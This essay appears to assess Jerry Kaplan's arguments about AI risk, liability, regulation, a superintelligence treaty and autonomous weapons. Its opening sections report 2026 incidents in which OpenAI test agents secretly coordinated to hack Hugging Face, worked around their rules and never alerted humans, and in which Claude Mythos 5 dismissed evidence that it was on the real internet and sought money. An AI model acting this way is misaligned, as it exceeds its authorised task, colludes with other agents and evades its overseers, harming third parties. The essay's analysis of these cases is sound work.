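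The rest of Kaplan's account doesn't hold up. The instructions allowed each agent to attack a practice target through one particular weakness, and no one had told the agents to attack a company. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the break-in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none did. Many of the agents probably never submitted results, because their runs stopped abruptly on July 12. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

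Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is the hardest behavior to reconcile with the idea that machines only follow instructions, since nobody had asked them to help the group. Some of them believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations. If that explains it, the agents carried a habit from training into a situation where no one wanted it, which is one of the ways alignment researchers expect unwanted goals to arise.

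These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and its analyses often favored the agents, so they warn that their account may be too charitable to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes Claude models that got into three organizations' systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it. Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated.

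In September, after finding a fourth case, Anthropic changed its mind and judged the behavior misaligned. It said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying of them, explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At one point it had looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. No one had told it to seek money, which makes this a small, real example of what Omohundro predicted.

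Kaplan could fairly cite the same assessment in his defense. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempts at concealment. One model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, down from 80 percent.

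None of these agents was close to taking over the world, and Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access within days. But the agents did serious harm while pursuing the kind of ordinary goals that Kaplan treats as reassuring. He can still call this a bug, but a machine that seized power because power helped it finish a task would also have a bug, and people might not get the chance to fix it. There is also now a partial answer to his question about how hard it could be to give HAL a rule. OpenAI's agents had a rule about which methods they could use, and they discussed it at length and worked to get around it. Anthropic searched its training process for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't find a single cause.

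### Would AI be more likely to save us?

Kaplan also thinks the fear of extinction is "easy to neuter". He asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the claim becomes. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to develop vaccines, perhaps even a universal one. AI might also help to stop an asteroid, limit climate change or prevent mass starvation. Road accidents kill over a million people a year, and he believes self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80 to 90 percent.

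These benefits could be enormous, and they're a good reason not to stop AI research altogether. But a technology can be more likely to save humanity than destroy it and still be too dangerous to build carelessly. Kaplan gives the example of an asteroid strike. An asteroid a kilometer wide, big enough to cause a worldwide disaster, hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance in any given century is about one in 5,000. An AI system that removed that risk but had a one-in-100 chance of killing everyone would add far more danger than it removed. The case for AI is stronger for pandemics and climate change, which are much more pressing, but the comparison still requires an estimate of the takeover risk. Kaplan doesn't offer one, because he believes he has already shown that the risk is negligible.

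Most of Kaplan's examples of AI's benefits don't require superintelligence. Self-driving cars already exist. Kaplan reports that Stanford researchers in fields from physics to history say AI is transforming their work, and he credits this to "merely the current early wave of AI systems". If current systems can do this much, people could enjoy many of these benefits without building the machines that Miotti fears.

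## Legal responsibility, regulation and autonomous weapons

Kaplan regards a machine that does harm as a badly designed product, but the victim still needs someone to sue. He has been thinking about this problem since long before ChatGPT, and his usual example is a robot that goes out for coffee.

In the version Kaplan told at the Carnegie Council in December 2016, the owner sends her robot to Starbucks, and on the way it pushes someone off the sidewalk and kills them. In Stanford Law School's notice for one of his talks, the robot is called the Homebot 3000 and pushes an elderly woman in front of a bus. Kaplan thinks it would feel wrong to charge the owner with murder, but he has no doubt that she bears some responsibility.

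Kaplan looks to the law on dogs to work out how much responsibility a robot's owner bears. If a dog kills somebody, whether its owner is responsible depends on the circumstances. Under the traditional rule, it depends on whether the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Many American states now make owners pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. If a robot had always behaved well before it harmed someone, its owner might owe nothing under the traditional rule but a great deal under the newer one.

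Kaplan thought self-driving cars would be simpler. In January 2016 he told another Carnegie Council audience that product liability law would hold the manufacturer responsible if a car didn't perform to the required standard. He also advised people who got into a dangerous situation to press the autopilot button and take their hands off the wheel. This was terrible advice, because the autopilots then on sale relied on the driver to keep watching the road. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned one third of the blame for a fatal crash to Tesla and two thirds to the driver, who had been looking for his dropped phone with Autopilot on. Kaplan's rule works better for driverless taxis.

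He describes a harder case in *Officer, arrest that robot!* (2015), an excerpt from his first AI book. The coffee robot sees a passer-by tackle a purse snatcher while a crowd cheers. Later it sees a man struggling with a woman and taking her purse, so it wrestles him to the ground. The two are married and were arguing over the car keys. The owner blames the manufacturer, but the manufacturer shows that it took reasonable care and that nothing like this had happened in millions of hours of use. Kaplan calls the result a "liability gap".

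Kaplan's fictional judge fills the gap with the slave codes, which treated enslaved people as property but punished them, rather than their owners, for crimes. The judge has the robot's memory erased and gives it to the victim for a year. The precedent is disturbing, and it shows the problem with blaming the robot. Slave owners kept the profits from enslaved people's work while those people took the punishment, and robot owners could do the same.

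The gap is also narrower than Kaplan suggests. He writes that the owner isn't responsible because she didn't know what the robot was doing. But employers generally have to pay for harm their employees do on the job, even harm they didn't know about, and a court could apply the same rule to robot owners. Manufacturers can also face strict liability, which makes them pay for some defects however careful they were. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT includes claims of both strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

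### Persons without feelings

Kaplan expects the law to grant some robots, "as a matter of expediency", a limited form of legal personhood, which is the status of holding rights and duties in law. Companies already have legal personhood. A robot would get particular rights by meeting particular conditions, and could lose them. Kaplan said these would not include the right to marry a human. A robot lawyer would have to pass the bar exam before it could practice, and a court could disbar it for misconduct.

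Kaplan doesn't think personhood requires consciousness. BP isn't conscious, but it was held accountable for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In his book, Kaplan requires only that a moral agent be able to recognize the moral consequences of its actions and act independently. To him, whether a robot feels anything is "fundamentally a religious question". He says that nobody knows what consciousness is, and that people who ask about it really want to know whether they owe the machine empathy.

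Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, connects the two issues more closely in an essay for the Yale Law Journal. She thinks advanced AI may come to notice how people treat it and may deserve ethical consideration, and she says people have long used personhood to give and withhold rights. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 also connects the two. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and forbid them to marry. By Kaplan's reasoning, a lack of sentience is no argument against personhood, since companies aren't sentient either.

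A better argument against holding robots legally responsible is that they have no money. A company can pay damages out of its assets, but a robot's victim could be left with nothing. Under Kaplan's plan, robots would therefore need to carry insurance.

Punishing a machine is also difficult. Kaplan points out that fines work on companies because companies want money, and concludes that the way to punish a machine is to obstruct its goals. (In 2015 he was more willing to say that machines had goals.) He expects the machine to change its behavior, perhaps after seeing other machines punished, but it might only learn to avoid getting caught.

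He also assumed that each robot would learn from its own experiences and become an individual, as identical twins do. Chatbots mostly run as many copies of one model, so disbarring a single copy would achieve nothing. A court would have to suspend the whole model, which would in effect punish the company that sells it. The entrance test would also have to be improved, since Kaplan no longer thinks the bar exam is enough.

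California keeps responsibility with people and companies. Under a state law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that it acted autonomously. That rules out the coffee robot owner's defense, "you didn't do it, the robot did". Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

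California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. Foreseeability is central to his case, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but none of the roughly 700 agents.

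According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Under an old legal rule, an owner whose dog has already bitten someone can't claim to be surprised the next time. The comparison helps California only if enough of the incidents happened before the July attack and were similar to it. Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact accident, so California wouldn't have to show that OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

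OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it's a risky defense because the attack is harder to call unforeseeable if the industry already knew about the problem.

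Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted differently, for example by the number of customers misled. If Kaplan is right that companies respond to punishment that costs them money, the claim on OpenAI's profits matters more than the penalties.

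### Crash tests for behavior

Kaplan would rather prevent such accidents than assign blame afterwards. In Communications of the ACM he proposes that autonomous systems pass certification exams before deployment, as cars go through crash tests. Each system would have a "Standard Operating Environment", a model of the conditions it was built for, and would switch to a "safe mode" whenever conditions no longer matched that model. A delivery robot designed for dry sidewalks might stop and call for help when it started to snow. Systems would also need some basic ethics for situations nobody had planned for, though Kaplan says they only have to behave morally, not be moral.

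He also wants robots to have good manners. He asks whether a robot should be allowed to stand in line for its owner, feed her parking meter or take a seat on a bus. Ticket scalpers' programs already jump the queue for popular concerts, and he thinks people would demand laws against it if they could see robots pushing in ahead of them.

Developers of driverless taxis already do something like this, limiting their cars to particular areas and conditions and programming them to pull over when something goes wrong. This is much harder with a general-purpose AI agent, which may encounter almost anything on the internet. Safe mode also works only if something detects that the system has left its proper environment. Claude Mythos 5 kept treating the real internet as a simulation, so the system can't be the only check.

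OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an exam before deployment would also have come too late, or the attack might even have happened during the exam. Kaplan's rules would have to cover how companies test their models as well as how they release them.

Kaplan is scornful of AI doomers, but he wants quite a lot of regulation. In his Persuasion essay he calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, under government standards that keep the cost to companies low. He compares this to the rules for aviation and nuclear energy, and says society shouldn't leave AI to companies "gunning to drive each other out of business". His plan is stricter than the voluntary reviews that, according to Miotti, the Trump administration set up in 2026.

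### Could a treaty ban superintelligence?

Unlike Kaplan, Miotti wants a ban on building superintelligence. He thinks countries could enforce it because so few companies can make the necessary hardware. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The data centers use as much power as small cities and are easy to see from space. Countries in the treaty would check on one another and could use sanctions or export controls against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

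Kaplan has two objections. First, no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, or research that leads toward superintelligence from research that doesn't, so a ban would have to stop all related research and take today's leading models off the market. Second, a satellite can't show what a data center is for, which might be mining bitcoin, streaming movies or processing Amazon orders. Treating every big data center as a superintelligence project, he writes, is like assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs.

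The best reply to both is in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Because nobody knows where the threshold is, the draft would require countries to stop well short of it by limiting how much computation anyone could use to train a model. If a developer exceeded the limits without permission, the treaty's agency would assume it was trying to build superintelligence. Speed limits work similarly, since the police don't have to prove that a driver was about to crash.

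The treaty would require monitoring of any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Besides looking at satellite pictures of data centers, inspectors would use technical methods to find out what the chips were doing. Companies could still use the chips to stream movies. A group small enough to go unmonitored would be of little use for secretly training a large model. Sixteen H100s can do at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take 20 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

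Some of this depends on methods that are still uncertain. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argues for a treaty but acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Kaplan is right that a ban would stop much useful research. Its supporters accept that loss because they think the alternative could be extinction.

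But his first objection also applies to his own plan, because a regulator who has to approve "the more powerful" systems has no exact test for which ones those are either. The regulator would probably pick a rough limit and adjust it later, as the draft treaty's agency would. Kaplan and Miotti mainly disagree about how great the danger is. If Kaplan thought extinction was a serious possibility, he would probably accept a rough limit too.

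### Weapons that choose their own targets

Kaplan made a similar argument against banning autonomous weapons. In July 2015, more than a thousand scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which they compared to chemical and biological weapons. Kaplan replied in the New York Times with *Robot Weapons* (2015). Nobody can control poison gas after releasing it, he wrote, but an AI weapon could spare civilians, stay within a set area and stop on command.

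His main example is the land mine. An ordinary mine blows up whoever steps on it, often long after the war is over. With a cheap camera and a few other sensors, a mine could distinguish a child from an adult, detect a uniform or a weapon, or ignore everything except military vehicles. Kaplan thought this would be a great improvement, and pointed out that the proposed ban would forbid it.

He also argued that a frightened soldier may shoot at anything that moves, while a machine has no fear, prejudice or instinct to save itself. Soldiers might die waiting for someone to approve a shot that a computer could have fired at once. Kaplan believed commanders are morally obliged to use a machine if it can do a dangerous job in a soldier's place. He thought a ban would fail because the weapons are cheap and fairly easy to make, and adversaries with different ethical standards would build them.

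His conditions were that the weapons be shown to be as effective as human soldiers and fully controllable. He also wanted international standards, proper testing and controls after deployment.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, called the land-mine example irresponsible. Most mines are buried, he wrote, so dirt would probably cover the camera. He added in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015) that 161 countries had signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and that making them seem more acceptable would be a major setback.

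A mine that used a camera above the ground would also have trouble identifying combatants. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, a debate among three experts, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that "'combatant' is not a visual category". Many fighters don't wear uniforms. The laws of war also protect uniformed soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, so a mine would have to recognize surrender and serious wounds too.

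Wallach's more important point is that Kaplan should have looked at war as a whole, not at individual battles. Wallach accepted that robots could save soldiers' lives. But a leader who doesn't expect to lose any troops may be quicker to attack. If robots halved the deaths in each war and leaders started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. A robot might also start a war by accident, which Wallach thought would wipe out all the benefits. Automated systems can react to one another very quickly, as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash, and a war would be much harder to reverse than a fall in share prices.

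He also feared that autonomous weapons would dilute responsibility, which is Kaplan's liability gap with much higher stakes. When a weapon kills the wrong people, the commander can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame how the army used it, and making the weapon a legal person wouldn't help.

Kaplan's argument that adversaries would ignore a ban is stronger. One of the Bulletin's experts, Paulo Santos, had signed the open letter as a pacifist, but he thought a ban would only drive the work into secret laboratories. He estimated that a robotics lab could build a crude autonomous weapon within weeks. Wallach cited the land-mine treaty as a success, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they felt threatened by Russia, which never joined. Still, most members have stayed, so a ban can do some good without binding everyone. Kaplan proposes international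 standards instead, but an enemy that would ignore a ban could ignore those too.

The war in Ukraine has also made full control look harder to achieve. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, but a drone that can find its own target can carry on without them. Kaplan suggested that a weapon could stop if it didn't receive a command to continue. This would be safer but would let the enemy disable the weapon by jamming the signal, so an army has a strong reason to leave the feature out.

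Governments have made little progress on the rules. On November 21, 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Kaplan's standards would have little effect without those three countries, which make many of these weapons.

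ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few cases, though not widely. This supports Kaplan's prediction that such weapons would spread without an agreement, but it doesn't show that they are better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Testing that would require comparing what the drones hit with what human operators hit in similar conditions, and armies have little reason to publish those records.
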